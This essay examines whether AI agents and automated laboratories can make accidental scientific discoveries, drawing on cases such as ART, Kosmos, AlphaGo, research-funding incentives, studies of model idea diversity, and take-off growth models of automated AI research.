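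Anthropic's announcement, last revised on 28 October, still describes ART's function as unknown. Human scientists found that the array produces distinct short RNA molecules while a phage infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. Yoon and colleagues think these RNAs may direct the enzyme, as guide RNAs direct CRISPR, but nobody has shown that ART edits genes. Zhang called the work "genuinely intriguing". Others were annoyed, and MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports a biologist's widely shared complaint that finding a cluster of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part.

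The history of CRISPR partly supports both sides. Researchers reported its repeats in 1987, but no one showed until 2012 that the system could cut DNA at chosen places. A few weeks after the 1987 report, CRISPR would have looked no more valuable than ART does now. It became valuable because many people spent years working out what the repeats were for, and they could not have known at the start that the work would lead to anything useful.

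### Kosmos answers the question it is given

*Kosmos* reports more findings with outside support, but most answer questions that people asked. In each cycle, the system runs up to ten analyses and literature searches, all chosen to serve the objective a scientist set.

In one run, Kosmos analyzed data from the brains of mice whose body temperature had fallen after researchers activated certain nerve cells. The cooling protected the mice from brain injury, and the researchers asked Kosmos which chemical changes might explain why. Kosmos found that some raw materials for DNA and RNA had become scarcer while the products made from them had increased. It concluded that the brain was recycling these molecules, which takes less energy than making them from scratch. The scientists who collected the data had reached the same conclusion in then-unpublished work, and their estimates for the 15 most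 affected chemicals were almost identical to those from Kosmos. Kosmos also tried to rule out that the brain was making the molecules from scratch, but the data could not settle this because they recorded amounts at a single moment and not rates of production.

The paper highlights seven discoveries. Three reproduce findings people had already made, and four add something new, such as a proposed mechanism of ageing in nerve cells. Expert scientists examined 102 statements from three reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. The figure was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for those based on the literature. For statements that combined the two into an interpretation, it was only 57.9%, which works out at 11 out of 19. That sample is very small, but accidental discovery depends on this kind of interpretation. Lewis Thomas, for example, understood his floppy-eared rabbits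 much better once he could connect them with Honor Fell's work on vitamin A.

Research groups that worked with Kosmos said that the number of valuable findings rose in proportion to the number of cycles, up to the 20 they tested. Running more cycles might not produce more unplanned discoveries, because Kosmos follows up an odd result only if it judges that the work would help with the objective. However, Kosmos keeps a shared record of what its analyses have found, so a scientist could later search that record for oddities it did not pursue.

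### Solutions that looked like mistakes

Some systems reach their goal in such a strange way that people learn something else from it. *AI Finds A Way* collects 26 anecdotes of surprising behaviour by AI, including 16 new accounts from the researchers involved. One is about a program that Mario Krenn used to design quantum optics experiments. Physicists at first dismissed some of its proposals as impossible, but later experiments showed that they worked.

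The program combined simulated optical components and calculated whether each arrangement would produce a quantum state the physicists had specified. They were mainly interested in entanglement, in which measurements on separate particles are more closely linked than classical physics allows. One design overlapped the paths of photons from different crystals, so that it was impossible to tell which crystal a photon had come from. Krenn and three colleagues developed this into a general method for producing entanglement. They reported in their 2017 paper, "Entanglement by Path Identity", that they had discovered the technique by analysing the output of a computer algorithm.

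The program found the arrangement it was searching for, much as Goodyear found his rubber. Krenn and his colleagues recognised that the arrangement contained a new method, which they had not been looking for and the program had no way to detect. A program that only pursues targets can therefore contribute to a serendipitous discovery if someone curious reads its output. That may become harder to arrange as the output grows, unless other AI systems can read it.

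AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind to play the board game Go, surprised people in a similar way. In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, it placed a stone where players learn from childhood not to put one. Some experts watching thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made an error, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days by playing against itself. It rediscovered corner openings that people had refined over many centuries, then dropped some in favour of its own, which top players now study.

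When a Go program is trained, moves that lead to more wins get higher scores, and the program plays them more often. It doesn't need to recognise that a move is odd. Training by reward can therefore find things that no human expert would have tried, as long as the reward measures what people want. It doesn't help with a finding that is valuable for a reason the reward doesn't measure.

### Proofs of famous problems

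Mathematics provides the best evidence that great results need not be accidental. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a paper by an unreleased version of Claude on the distribution of prime numbers. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called it AI's first major advance on the subject, but stressed that the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem about the primes, was still open. A proof found with the help of AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026.

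These were directed discoveries. Mathematicians had stated the Riemann hypothesis precisely and agreed that it was important long before computers existed, so an AI system working on it did not have to decide what was worth proving. People could also check whether an argument succeeded. Systems that can solve problems this difficult could do a great deal of valuable research without ever making an accidental discovery.

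Somebody still had to pose the problem. Bernhard Riemann raised his hypothesis, one of the most important questions in mathematics, in an 1859 paper as a by-product of his work on counting primes. He wrote that he had set aside the search for a proof after a few brief attempts because he did not need one for the paper.

Experimental science has well-posed problems too, but candidate solutions are harder to check. Bacteriologists in 1928 could easily have described the drug they wanted, one that killed bacteria without harming the patient, but they could only have identified it by making each candidate, purifying it and testing it on animals. Penicillin nearly failed at the purification step.

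### What a laboratory can record

An automated laboratory uses robots to run experiments and an algorithm to choose the next one. The imaginary laboratory that discarded a new antibiotic as a 0% yield needed to record more data, but every sensor costs money and somebody has to guess which ones will be useful. For example, a camera would have recorded the clear zone on Fleming's plate but not the sweetness of saccharin, which Fahlberg discovered by taste.

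In *Imagined Worlds* (1997), the physicist Freeman Dyson counted about twenty scientific revolutions driven by new tools over five centuries, and seven driven by new concepts. He wrote that a new concept explains old things in new ways, while a new tool uncovers new things that need explaining. His tally depends on what he considered a revolution. But if it is broadly right, a laboratory that runs a thousand experiments with a new kind of instrument could discover more than a laboratory that runs a million with familiar ones.

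The need for new tools limits automated research only if people have to supply all of them. Krenn's program designed experimental set-ups that no physicist had thought of, and one of the seven highlighted Kosmos runs developed a new method of analysis. Neither had to build a physical instrument. Building one takes materials, workshops and time, so it would be harder to speed up than analysis, even for a system that was good at design.

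ART is a good example of a discovery that depended on a tool. Cheap DNA sequencing filled public databases with billions of protein sequences, and Yoon and colleagues report that these databases now double in size every four years. Sequencing machines had recorded the repeats before the agents started work, but no one had noticed the array. AI agents should be especially useful for accidental discovery in fields like this, where instruments have recorded far more than people can read.

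Agents also have to retrieve the records correctly. Anthropic describes a test in which several AI agents, including Claude, had to collect sequences from a public virus database. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when researchers gave the agents a conventional program that retrieved the sequences in a fixed way. An agent cannot notice an anomaly in records it failed to download, and an incomplete download may introduce false anomalies.

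### Laboratories that look for accidents

Automated experiments can still produce accidental discoveries. In 2011 the chemists Andrew McNally, Christopher Prier and David MacMillan described a strategy they called "accelerated serendipity". They used automated equipment to test many more or less random combinations of chemicals and looked for products that nobody had anticipated. They found a light-driven reaction that joins two common kinds of molecule into benzylic amines, a structure found in many medicines and hard to make from simple ingredients by other means.

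McNally and colleagues differed from the imaginary yield-maximising laboratory mainly in judging each experiment by whether anything unexpected had formed. Their equipment brought many combinations of chemicals together and made the odd results easy to see. The chemists then judged which product was worth developing, and no language model was involved.

Their method still had a target of a kind, since they were looking for new reactions and found one. It also suited chemistry unusually well. An instrument can detect a new molecule that nobody predicted, and chemists can quickly repeat a reaction to confirm the result. A biologist looking for "anything unexpected" in a dish of cells would have far more to measure and many more false alarms.

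SciLink, described in *Operationalizing Serendipity*, applies a similar idea to microscopy. Specialised programs first turn an image into measurements, such as the position and type of each atom. A language model then writes a list of claims about everything in the data, including features unrelated to the experiment's purpose. The system turns each claim into a question, such as whether anyone has observed a certain defect in a certain material, and searches the literature for an answer. It then scores the claim from 1, for textbook knowledge, to 5, for a discovery that challenges established theory. A claim that looks new can lead to a computer simulation or a suggestion for the next experiment.

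SciLink can flag a feature that nobody asked about. This addresses a weakness in KEKADA and AutoDiscovery, which detect surprises only in the answers to questions already posed. So far, the researchers have only demonstrated SciLink on three examples, including an image of a single layer of molybdenum disulfide. They say their main aim was to show how the system works, not to report new discoveries.

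Novelty is also an imperfect guide to value. A scratch on the sample or a fault in the microscope may produce a pattern that no paper has reported, and so receive a high score. Fleming's plate was important, but a system like SciLink might have given it a 2, the score for a finding already reported, because several scientists had described the effect of moulds on bacteria before him. Searches of the published literature also miss unpublished work, such as Mestre's dissertation in the ART dispute.

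| Case | What people asked for | What the system found | Who saw that it mattered | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Interesting new reverse transcriptases | A repeat array beside a known enzyme | An agent, then human reviewers | The array is active, but its function is unknown |
| Kosmos | An answer to a scientist's question | Mostly answers to that question | Kosmos and the scientists | Three findings match human work, and experts support the others |
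| Krenn's program | A set-up that produces a specified quantum state | A set-up that contained a new method | Krenn and colleagues | Later experiments worked |
| AlphaGo | Wins at Go | A move that experts would have avoided | Expert players | It helped to win the game |
| Accelerated serendipity | Any unexpected product | A reaction driven by light | The chemists | They developed it into a usable method |
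| SciLink | Any observation missing from the literature | Demonstrations only | Not applicable | Not applicable |

No AI system in these cases left its assigned task to pursue something valuable it had come across. ART comes closest to showing that an agent can notice an unforeseen feature and start to investigate it. Krenn's program contributed to a more clearly serendipitous discovery, but it was people who noticed it. The 2011 reaction suggests that a laboratory can get useful accidents without a curious machine if it sets a goal broad enough to include them.

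### What companies don't announce

A handful of successes cannot show how often AI systems make unplanned discoveries, and this sample is more selective than most. Anthropic used the ART announcement to introduce its new life sciences group and laboratory. Edison Scientific, the company behind Kosmos, chose which seven discoveries to highlight. *AI Finds A Way* set out to collect surprises. A company has little reason to publicise a search that found nothing, and it usually doesn't know about the anomalies its agents missed.

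The bias may also work in the other direction. A scientist who spots something strange in a chart made by an AI agent will probably publish it as her own discovery, perhaps with a line about the software. Nobody would then count it among the accidental discoveries that AI helped produce.

An AI agent's transcript can show what it looked at and what it did next, so the company that ran it can count the discoveries it missed. Fleming's colleagues, who glanced at his plate and ignored it, left no such record. For ART, Anthropic could ask outside biologists to examine a random 100 of the roughly 3,480 candidate systems that did not make the final 20. If they judged two of them to be as interesting as ART, that would suggest about 70 such systems among the 3,480. The biologists should also examine some of the enzymes that the agents rejected before drawing up the list of 3,500, since an agent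 may have dismissed the strangest sequences as errors in the data.

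## Incentives to explore, for scientists and for AI agents

An agent that investigates an odd result has less time for its assigned work. AutoDiscovery's scoring formula balanced a similar tradeoff between exploitation (using the option that currently looks best) and exploration (trying one of unknown value). Scientists face the same choice, known as the explore-exploit problem, and economists have studied which rewards lead people to explore.

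Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, starts with a worker who has two periods and two methods. The conventional method succeeds with a known probability *p*. The new method has a lower expected chance of success, *e*, but one success with it would raise the estimate to *q*, which is higher than *p*. A worker who tries the new method keeps using it after a success and returns to the old one after a failure. Over the two periods, trying the new method is worthwhile if

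*e* ≥ *p* / (1 + *q* − *p*)

If *p* is 50% and *q* is 75%, the new method is worth trying as long as its expected chance of success is at least 40%. The worker accepts a chance of success up to ten percentage points lower in the first period in return for information. With more periods the threshold is lower, because the worker can use a better method for longer.

The threshold is also lower for a team, since everyone can adopt what one member discovers. If one of *n* workers explores and all share the result, *n*(*q* − *p*) replaces *q* − *p* in the formula. For 1,000 copies of an AI agent, the threshold would fall from 40% to about 0.2%. It can therefore be worthwhile for a few agents in a large group to try very unpromising ideas, provided the others can use what they find.

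Investigating anomalies is an inefficient kind of exploration because most of them are faults. Suppose that 100,000 automated experiments produce 100 valuable anomalies and 2,000 artefacts, odd results caused by faults such as a loose cable. A detector that catches 90% of the valuable anomalies and wrongly flags 10% of the artefacts would produce 290 leads, of which 90 are valuable and 200 are false. If there were only 10 valuable anomalies, the same detector would find 9 of them among 209 leads, and about 96% of the follow-up work would be wasted.

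The amount of work each follow-up takes matters just as much. If checking a lead takes as much work as ten ordinary experiments, checking all 290 adds about 3% to the work of the original experiments. If it takes as much as a thousand, the follow-ups require nearly three times as much work as the original experiments. Nobody knows realistic values for these numbers.

### Rewards that tolerate failure

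Manso then adds an employer, who sees only whether the worker succeeded. If the employer pays for every success, the worker will prefer the conventional method, which is more likely to succeed at first. If pay doesn't depend on success, the worker may do nothing. Manso shows that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates early failure, or even rewards it, and pays well for later success. A worker who explores in the first period learns something that makes success in the second more likely, so paying for late success rewards exploration without rewarding idleness.

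Under this contract, a worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails, although each succeeds once. The worker also needs prompt feedback and must trust the employer to keep to the long-term plan after a bad start.

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso tested the theory in a laboratory experiment on business strategy. One group of participants received a fixed wage, another a share of all profits, and a third a share of the profits from only the second half of the experiment. The third group could experiment early without losing pay, and they explored more than the others.

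### The Howard Hughes investigators

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail, and they advised him to drop it. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." The work won him a share of a Nobel Prize in 2007.

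Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) use this story in *Incentives and Creativity* to introduce a comparison of two ways of funding biologists. A standard NIH grant lasts three to five years, pays for a specified project and is hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit organisation, chooses "people, not projects". It usually appoints investigators for five years, lets them change direction, and continues their funding for two years if it ends the appointment. Its first review is also lenient. About 16% of investigators lost their appointments at the first review and 28% at the second, and recent achievements significantly affected the decision only at the second.

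HHMI chooses outstanding scientists, so comparing them with typical NIH grantees would be misleading. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared 73 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied on grants, mainly from the NIH. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from characteristics such as highly cited papers, NIH funding, career age and type of laboratory. They then removed people with no close counterpart in the other group, leaving 69 HHMI investigators and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI investigators and compared how each group's output changed.

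HHMI appointment raised the number of papers by 39%, the number among the most cited 5% by 55%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 97%. HHMI investigators and the comparison group performed similarly for the first few years, and the gap opened only four or five years after appointment, so an evaluation after three years would have missed it. HHMI investigators also changed topics more, with about 10% less overlap between the subject keywords of their earlier and later papers.

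The investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited work from before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign that the investigators were taking more risks. But total output rose by about the same percentage, so the share of such papers may hardly have changed, though the comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different methods. The increase in highly cited papers and the change of topics are better evidence of exploration.

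The study cannot fully separate the effect of HHMI's rules from the effect of its money. HHMI investigators published no more per dollar of funding than NIH grantees. The selection committee may also have picked people who were about to branch out anyway. The study measures exploration of every kind, including deliberate gambles like Capecchi's, so it does not show that HHMI investigators followed up more accidental findings.

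Coburn's *Why researchers change direction* reports on interviews with 21 biomedical researchers. Almost all of them emphasised serendipity, and several said it had come from failures. Many of those who changed direction could do so because their funding gave them some protected space. One compared funders to trains, which can only go to a fixed destination, and jeeps, which can explore the landscape.

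NIH grant renewals seem to favor investigators who stay close to their earlier research. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 periods of NIH funding between 1980 and 2015. The NIH was 6.9 percentage points less likely to renew the 10% of grants that had moved furthest from the investigator's earlier research than the 10% that had moved least. On three other measures of risk, the penalty ranged from 4.0 to 11.1 points. The data cover only successful applications, so some investigators who changed direction may have chosen not to apply for renewal. Some caution about risky projects may also be sensible. But when the NIH did renew riskier grants, patents cited the resulting papers more often, which suggests that the penalty was too large.

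### Experiments chosen at random

Better rewards can make a scientist willing to explore, but they do not determine where to look. In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman simulated groups of scientists in an artificial world to compare ways of choosing experiments. The world consists of 2, 10 or 30 clusters of points, and each point has 20 or 100 measurable properties. To run an experiment, a simulated scientist sets one property and observes the others. Each scientist's theory is a small neural network trained to compress the observations and reconstruct them. The scientists can share data or theories, and each group collects up to 300 observations.

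Dubova and colleagues ran about 9,000 simulations of scientists choosing experiments, with different worlds, group sizes and ways of sharing information. Some simulated scientists looked near observations that their theory explained well, to confirm it. Others looked near observations that it explained badly, to challenge it, or near points where two theories disagreed. Still others looked for points as different as possible from those already seen, and the rest chose experiments at random. Random choice produced the most accurate theories of the whole simulated world, seeking novelty came second, and seeking confirmation came last.

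The scientists could not have discovered this from their own data. Those who looked for confirmation had theories that fitted their observations very well, because they had collected observations that were easy to explain. Those who chose experiments at random had theories that fitted less well, but to a more varied and representative sample. The ranking of the strategies stayed the same when the scientists started with a better theory, and it held even though every strategy already included 10% random experiments.

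Looking near badly explained observations, a strategy similar to KEKADA's rule of pursuing surprises, also did worse than choosing at random. This suggests that agents shouldn't spend all their time on anomalies, since they might learn a lot about one unusual part of a subject and misunderstand the rest.

The result may not carry over to real laboratories. Dubova and colleagues scored each theory on how well it explained the whole simulated world, whereas in real science one valuable discovery can justify years of research that explains little else. They acknowledge that their scoring gave no credit to groups whose members specialised. Every simulated experiment also cost the same, and instruments never failed. In real chemistry, most random mixtures produce nothing interesting, and people have to decide which variables to randomise. The chemists who used "accelerated serendipity" chose promising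 types of ingredient, then combined them more or less at random.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley reached a related conclusion in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), their paper on "novelty search". They evolved programs to steer a simulated robot through a maze. One method favoured programs whose robot finished closer to the exit. In a maze where the direct route led to a dead end, this method usually got stuck, because the robot had to move away from the exit before it could reach it. Novelty search ignored the distance to the exit and favoured programs whose robot finished somewhere new, and it found the exit far more reliably. But when the maze had a gap in its outer wall, most of the advantage disappeared, because the robot could keep finding new places outside.

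Novelty search did well in the maze because it only had to find one successful route. Dubova's novelty-seeking agents had to describe a whole world, and the unusual points they collected gave them a distorted picture of it. Accidental discovery is more like the maze, since one valuable finding can be enough. But the maze's outer wall limited where the search could go, and laboratory research has no such limit, so a program that rewards novelty alone could keep producing results that are new but useless.

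### What training rewards in an AI agent

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers resembles the pay-for-performance contract in Manso's theory. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely. An agent that spends half a run on an anomaly unrelated to its task gets no reward for it, and scores worse if it runs out of time. Benchmarks create a similar incentive for developers. Some graders also penalise agents for following evidence that contradicts the expected answer.

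An AI agent may not fear dismissal or want money as an employee does, but training still makes rewarded behaviour more common. If exploring lowers the agent's score on every problem, training will tend to remove it.

Training can also reduce variety when it rewards all correct methods equally. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports that models can end up giving less varied answers and exploring too little even though the training objective does not penalise unusual methods. This is partly because training can only reinforce methods that appear in the sampled answers. If a model uses an unusual method in 1% of its answers and writes eight answers per problem, none of the eight will use that method on about 92% of problems. Training on those problems cannot reinforce the method, however good it is.

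Many proposed remedies add a reward for diversity, but they too can only reward answers that the model produced. The paper's replay method aims to recover the missing answers. On six mathematics benchmarks, it balanced accuracy and diversity better than existing methods. The tests used two sizes of one older model family, Qwen2.5. Finding different ways to solve a given problem is also very different from noticing a problem that nobody has posed.

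### How similar models' ideas are

Whether many AI agents would explore more than a single agent depends partly on how much their ideas differ. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues argued that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind". They asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers fell into two main groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

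In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. About 80% of the 750 answers included a river, but the other comparisons varied, and included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. Time was also one of the least diverse of the 12 topics they tried.

Jiang and colleagues treated a text-similarity score above 0.8 as a sign that two answers were nearly the same. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20–32% of pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8 because they answered the same prompt. Ordinary pairs of answers passed the threshold two to three times as often, so the shared prompt did not explain all of the similarity. But neither team collected human answers for comparison, so the studies cannot show whether people would have been more original.

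*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared AI-generated product ideas with human ones. The AI ideas appealed more to potential customers on average and were seven times as likely to rank in the best 10%, but they were also more alike. A company that wants one good product might reasonably prefer them, but their similarity could be a drawback in a scientific field that needs people to try different things.

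*Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) finds that models fail to produce some good human ideas, and that these gaps persisted across 66 models and when people worked with AI. Running more copies of a model will eventually produce a good idea that is merely rare in its output, but not one that is missing from every model.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison in science, in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They gave 26 models the background and central puzzle of recent papers, but not the hypotheses, and asked for new ones. 6,749 scientists rated ideas based on their own papers. Models that answer immediately tended to produce similar hypotheses, but models trained to reason first covered a wider range. This suggests that language models do not inevitably produce similar ideas.

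Every model, however, was less likely than people to propose that two things are unrelated or that a treatment has no effect. Bao and colleagues suggest that models learn this from journals, which publish few such findings. An agent that rarely considers "no effect" may be slow to notice an anomaly in which an expected effect is missing.

Simple changes to the prompt can restore some variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably made answers more diverse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several answers and their probabilities, then picks one at random using those probabilities. The guide attributes much of the lost variety to human raters, who tend to prefer familiar text when judging answers for training.

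More variety isn't always useful. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) generated research directions for 24 AI researchers and found repeated ideas even in this small group. The directions suited their intended researchers much better than they suited the others, so shuffling them would have given each person more varied but less useful directions. Similarly, an agent following an anomaly needs an unusual explanation that still fits the information it has about the experiment.

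Like the test by Bisht and colleagues, these studies measure what models propose, not what they notice. Agents working on different data might still notice different oddities.

### A narrower range of topics

Scientists who use AI may also converge on the same subjects. Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences for *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2026). They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI and found about 311,000. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations.

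Hao and colleagues measured breadth by converting each paper into a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then compared equal-sized samples of AI papers and other papers, and found that the AI papers covered a region 4.63% narrower. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, so they formed fewer connected lines of research. The narrowing most likely occurred because scientists used AI more in areas that already had plenty of data.

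The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers, so it does not mean that science as a whole has shrunk by that much. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total. Most of the evidence also predates language models, and the methods that Hao and colleagues count as AI include decades-old statistical techniques. They acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation. Individual AI papers, however, led to follow-up work on a slightly wider range of subjects than other papers did.

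If research concentrates on data-rich subjects, agents could find more overlooked oddities like ART. But they will find none in subjects where nobody has collected data, and if scientists earn more citations by staying where data are plentiful, fewer of them will collect data elsewhere.

### Letting machines judge what is worth pursuing

Developers are also building systems that recommend what scientists should study. Some predict which concepts researchers will soon connect, and others, such as Google's AI co-scientist, generate and rank hypotheses. In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, the philosopher Donal Khosrowi raises four concerns about such systems. These concerns apply equally to an AI agent that decides which anomalies to follow.

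If a system forecasts that a topic will become important, scientists may start working on it because of the forecast, which would make the forecast look accurate even if the topic was a poor choice. The system might speed up good research or open up new directions, but it might also draw scientists away from worthwhile projects. Khosrowi notes that observing the system in use cannot show what scientists would have done without it. A randomised trial that gave recommendations to only some laboratories could help, though it might take years to tell whose choices were better.

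The research that scientists are likely to do is not always good research. A system trained on published papers may predict a link between a material and a property because well-funded laboratories happen to study both. In response, Sourati and Evans (2023) built systems that look for promising ideas people are unlikely to pursue. Khosrowi answers that being neglected does not make an idea good either. Choosing which ideas to pursue still requires an independent standard of what is worthwhile.

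AI systems may be too conservative, combining familiar ideas well but failing to suggest new ways of thinking about a subject. However, the AI co-scientist's top-ranked hypothesis about how genes move between bacteria matched a mechanism that researchers had confirmed but not yet published. Khosrowi regards such demonstrations as too carefully selected to settle the matter. ART is further evidence that a system can spot something unfamiliar, though people had chosen a promising place to look.

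*Choosing research involves values.* Whether a new treatment matters more than a new material depends on what people need. Khosrowi objects to having people set the goals and machines find the best way to reach them, because scientists often discover what they value as the work proceeds. Accidental discoveries are an extreme case, because their value may be unrelated to the original goal.

A sceptic could reply to all four concerns that human judgement has the same faults. NIH reviewers told Capecchi to drop his best project, and Bao and colleagues found that scientists preferred AI ideas that resembled their own. Khosrowi answers that automation repeats one set of faults on a much larger scale. If one panel rejects a scientist, they can try another with different members, but a second copy of the same model will probably give the same answer. He also accepts that people can often correct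 a machine's faults more easily than their own, at least in principle.

AI models are not yet reliable judges of hypotheses. When Bao and colleagues asked three AI systems to rate the hypotheses, the ratings correlated only weakly with the scientists' own (0.35 at best, where 1 would be perfect agreement). They then trained a small model on the scientists' ratings. In biology, it matched a scientist's judgement of which of two hypotheses was more novel 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This kind of judgement therefore seems at least partly learnable, but a model trained on scientists' opinions will also learn to undervalue whatever those scientists do.

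### Assigning copies to odd results

A laboratory could assign some copies of an agent solely to investigate odd results. The main agent would then only have to report an anomaly before continuing its task. When Kellner's rabbits' ears drooped, he could not hand off the investigation this way, and pursuing it himself meant neglecting his own research.

The copies could start with checks that need no new experiments, such as reading instrument logs and looking for similar results in old data. In the example of 290 leads, suppose these checks eliminated 150 of the 200 artefacts and mistakenly discarded 10 of the 90 real anomalies. The laboratory would then have 130 leads to test physically, and 80 of them would be real. Copying an agent does not copy the equipment, so the physical tests would still limit how many anomalies the laboratory could pursue.

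The copies would also need to differ from one another. If ten independent reviewers each had a 50% chance of dismissing a valuable anomaly, all ten would dismiss it only about 0.1% of the time, compared with 50% if they were copies that always agreed. It would help to use different models, give copies different information and assign some results at random. The random sample should include results that no agent had flagged, because otherwise the laboratory could not estimate how many anomalies it was missing.

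Rewarding these copies is difficult because the value of an anomaly may take years to appear, and developers cannot wait that long to train a model. They could train agents in simulated laboratories with planted anomalies, where the right answer is known at once. For real research, a laboratory could follow HHMI, which asked investigators to submit only their five best papers for renewal. The laboratory could judge its exploring agents every few years by their best findings and ignore the many leads that failed. It would still have to penalise false claims, or the agents could report everything as a discovery.

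Someone also has to pay for exploration. A company that wants a higher chemical yield has little reason to investigate a dead culture that might contain an antibiotic, unless it can sell or license the antibiotic. An AI developer studying its own models has a stronger incentive, because it can use an unexpected finding about training in many later projects.

Public funders are better placed to pay for findings that would mainly benefit other people. Azoulay and Greenblatt point out that a funder that supports many projects can absorb failures more easily than a single scientist can, as long as the projects do not all fail for the same reason. But officials answer to politicians who want steady success. A funder could reduce that pressure by setting aside a fixed share of each grant for unplanned leads and announcing beforehand that most of them will fail. It could extend the scheme to industry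 by offering to pay for laboratory tests of odd results that companies have no use for, but the companies would first have to share records they usually keep private.

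## What unplanned discovery does to forecasts of automated research

Forecasts of automated research rarely mention accidental discovery. They model research as effort that produces better technology, and accidental discoveries affect only the numbers that relate the two. If AI agents make fewer accidental discoveries than people, some of those numbers are too optimistic. Depending on which ones, take-off could come slightly later than forecast or not happen at all.

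### The growth equation

Most take-off models start from an equation that economists use for technological progress in general:

*g* = *k* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*A* is the level of technology, such as how much a developer can achieve with a given amount of computing power, and *g* is the rate at which *A* grows. *L* is research effort, and *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra effort speeds up growth. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is lower, the growth rate rises by less because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology improves.

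While people do the research, *L* rises slowly and ideas keep getting harder to find. Once AI systems do it, better technology also supplies more researchers, or better ones. If *L* grows in proportion to *A*, the equation becomes

*g* = *k* × *A*^(λ − β)

Growth then accelerates if λ/β is greater than 1. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, a ratio of 1.2. Each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by about 7%, so after ten doublings progress is twice as fast as at the start. If β is 0.7 instead, progress after ten doublings is half as fast as at the start.

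A shortage of unplanned findings could lower *k* or raise β in this equation. If such findings have always contributed a tenth of progress and agents make none of them, *k* falls by a tenth and every stage of the take-off takes about 11% longer. But unplanned findings may instead matter because they open up new areas in which ideas are easy to find for a while. Without them, researchers would exhaust the existing areas sooner, which amounts to a higher β. In the example, raising β from 0.5 to 0.6 is enough to end the acceleration.

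Nobody has measured which of these is closer to the truth. The transformer, the machine learning innovation that most clearly opened up a new area, came from directed work. This is a reason to prefer the milder version for AI research, though one large example can't settle the question.

### Forethought's estimates

In their 2025 Forethought paper, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson described automated AI R&D as covering the whole research cycle and used the history of software to judge whether λ/β is above 1. This is roughly true if the efficiency of AI software has doubled more often than the research effort behind it. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden gave a central estimate of about 1.2 for the ratio, within a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They guessed that a take-off driven by software alone had about a 60% chance of compressing more than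 three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

The historical data measure gains made by human researchers, including any they stumbled on while looking for something else. Applying the same ratio to AI systems assumes that they will gain as much from accidents for the same effort, or make up the difference in other ways. A ratio of 1.2 leaves little margin, since a reduction of one-sixth would bring it down to 1. However, the range is so wide that such an adjustment would hardly be noticeable. Naam's calculation that the feedback is far too weak to sustain itself is another sign of how little the data settle.

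Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, conclude that the whole debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve both.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, divides the automation of AI research into stages in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). In this model, AI systems first take over all of a leading developer's coding. They then improve at *research taste*, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Once they match the best human researcher, the developer no longer needs human researchers. In the last stage, the AI systems improve themselves until they approach the limits of intelligence, unless a lack of computing power stalls progress first.

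The model calculates research effort by multiplying taste by the number of experiments the project can run. Faster coding matters less as computing power for experiments runs short, so the fastest take-offs depend on taste. They usually require a "taste-only singularity", in which progress improves the AI's taste faster than it makes new ideas harder to find. With the original settings of Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, this singularity occurred in 38% of simulations. The median simulation took five years to get from automated coding to superintelligence.

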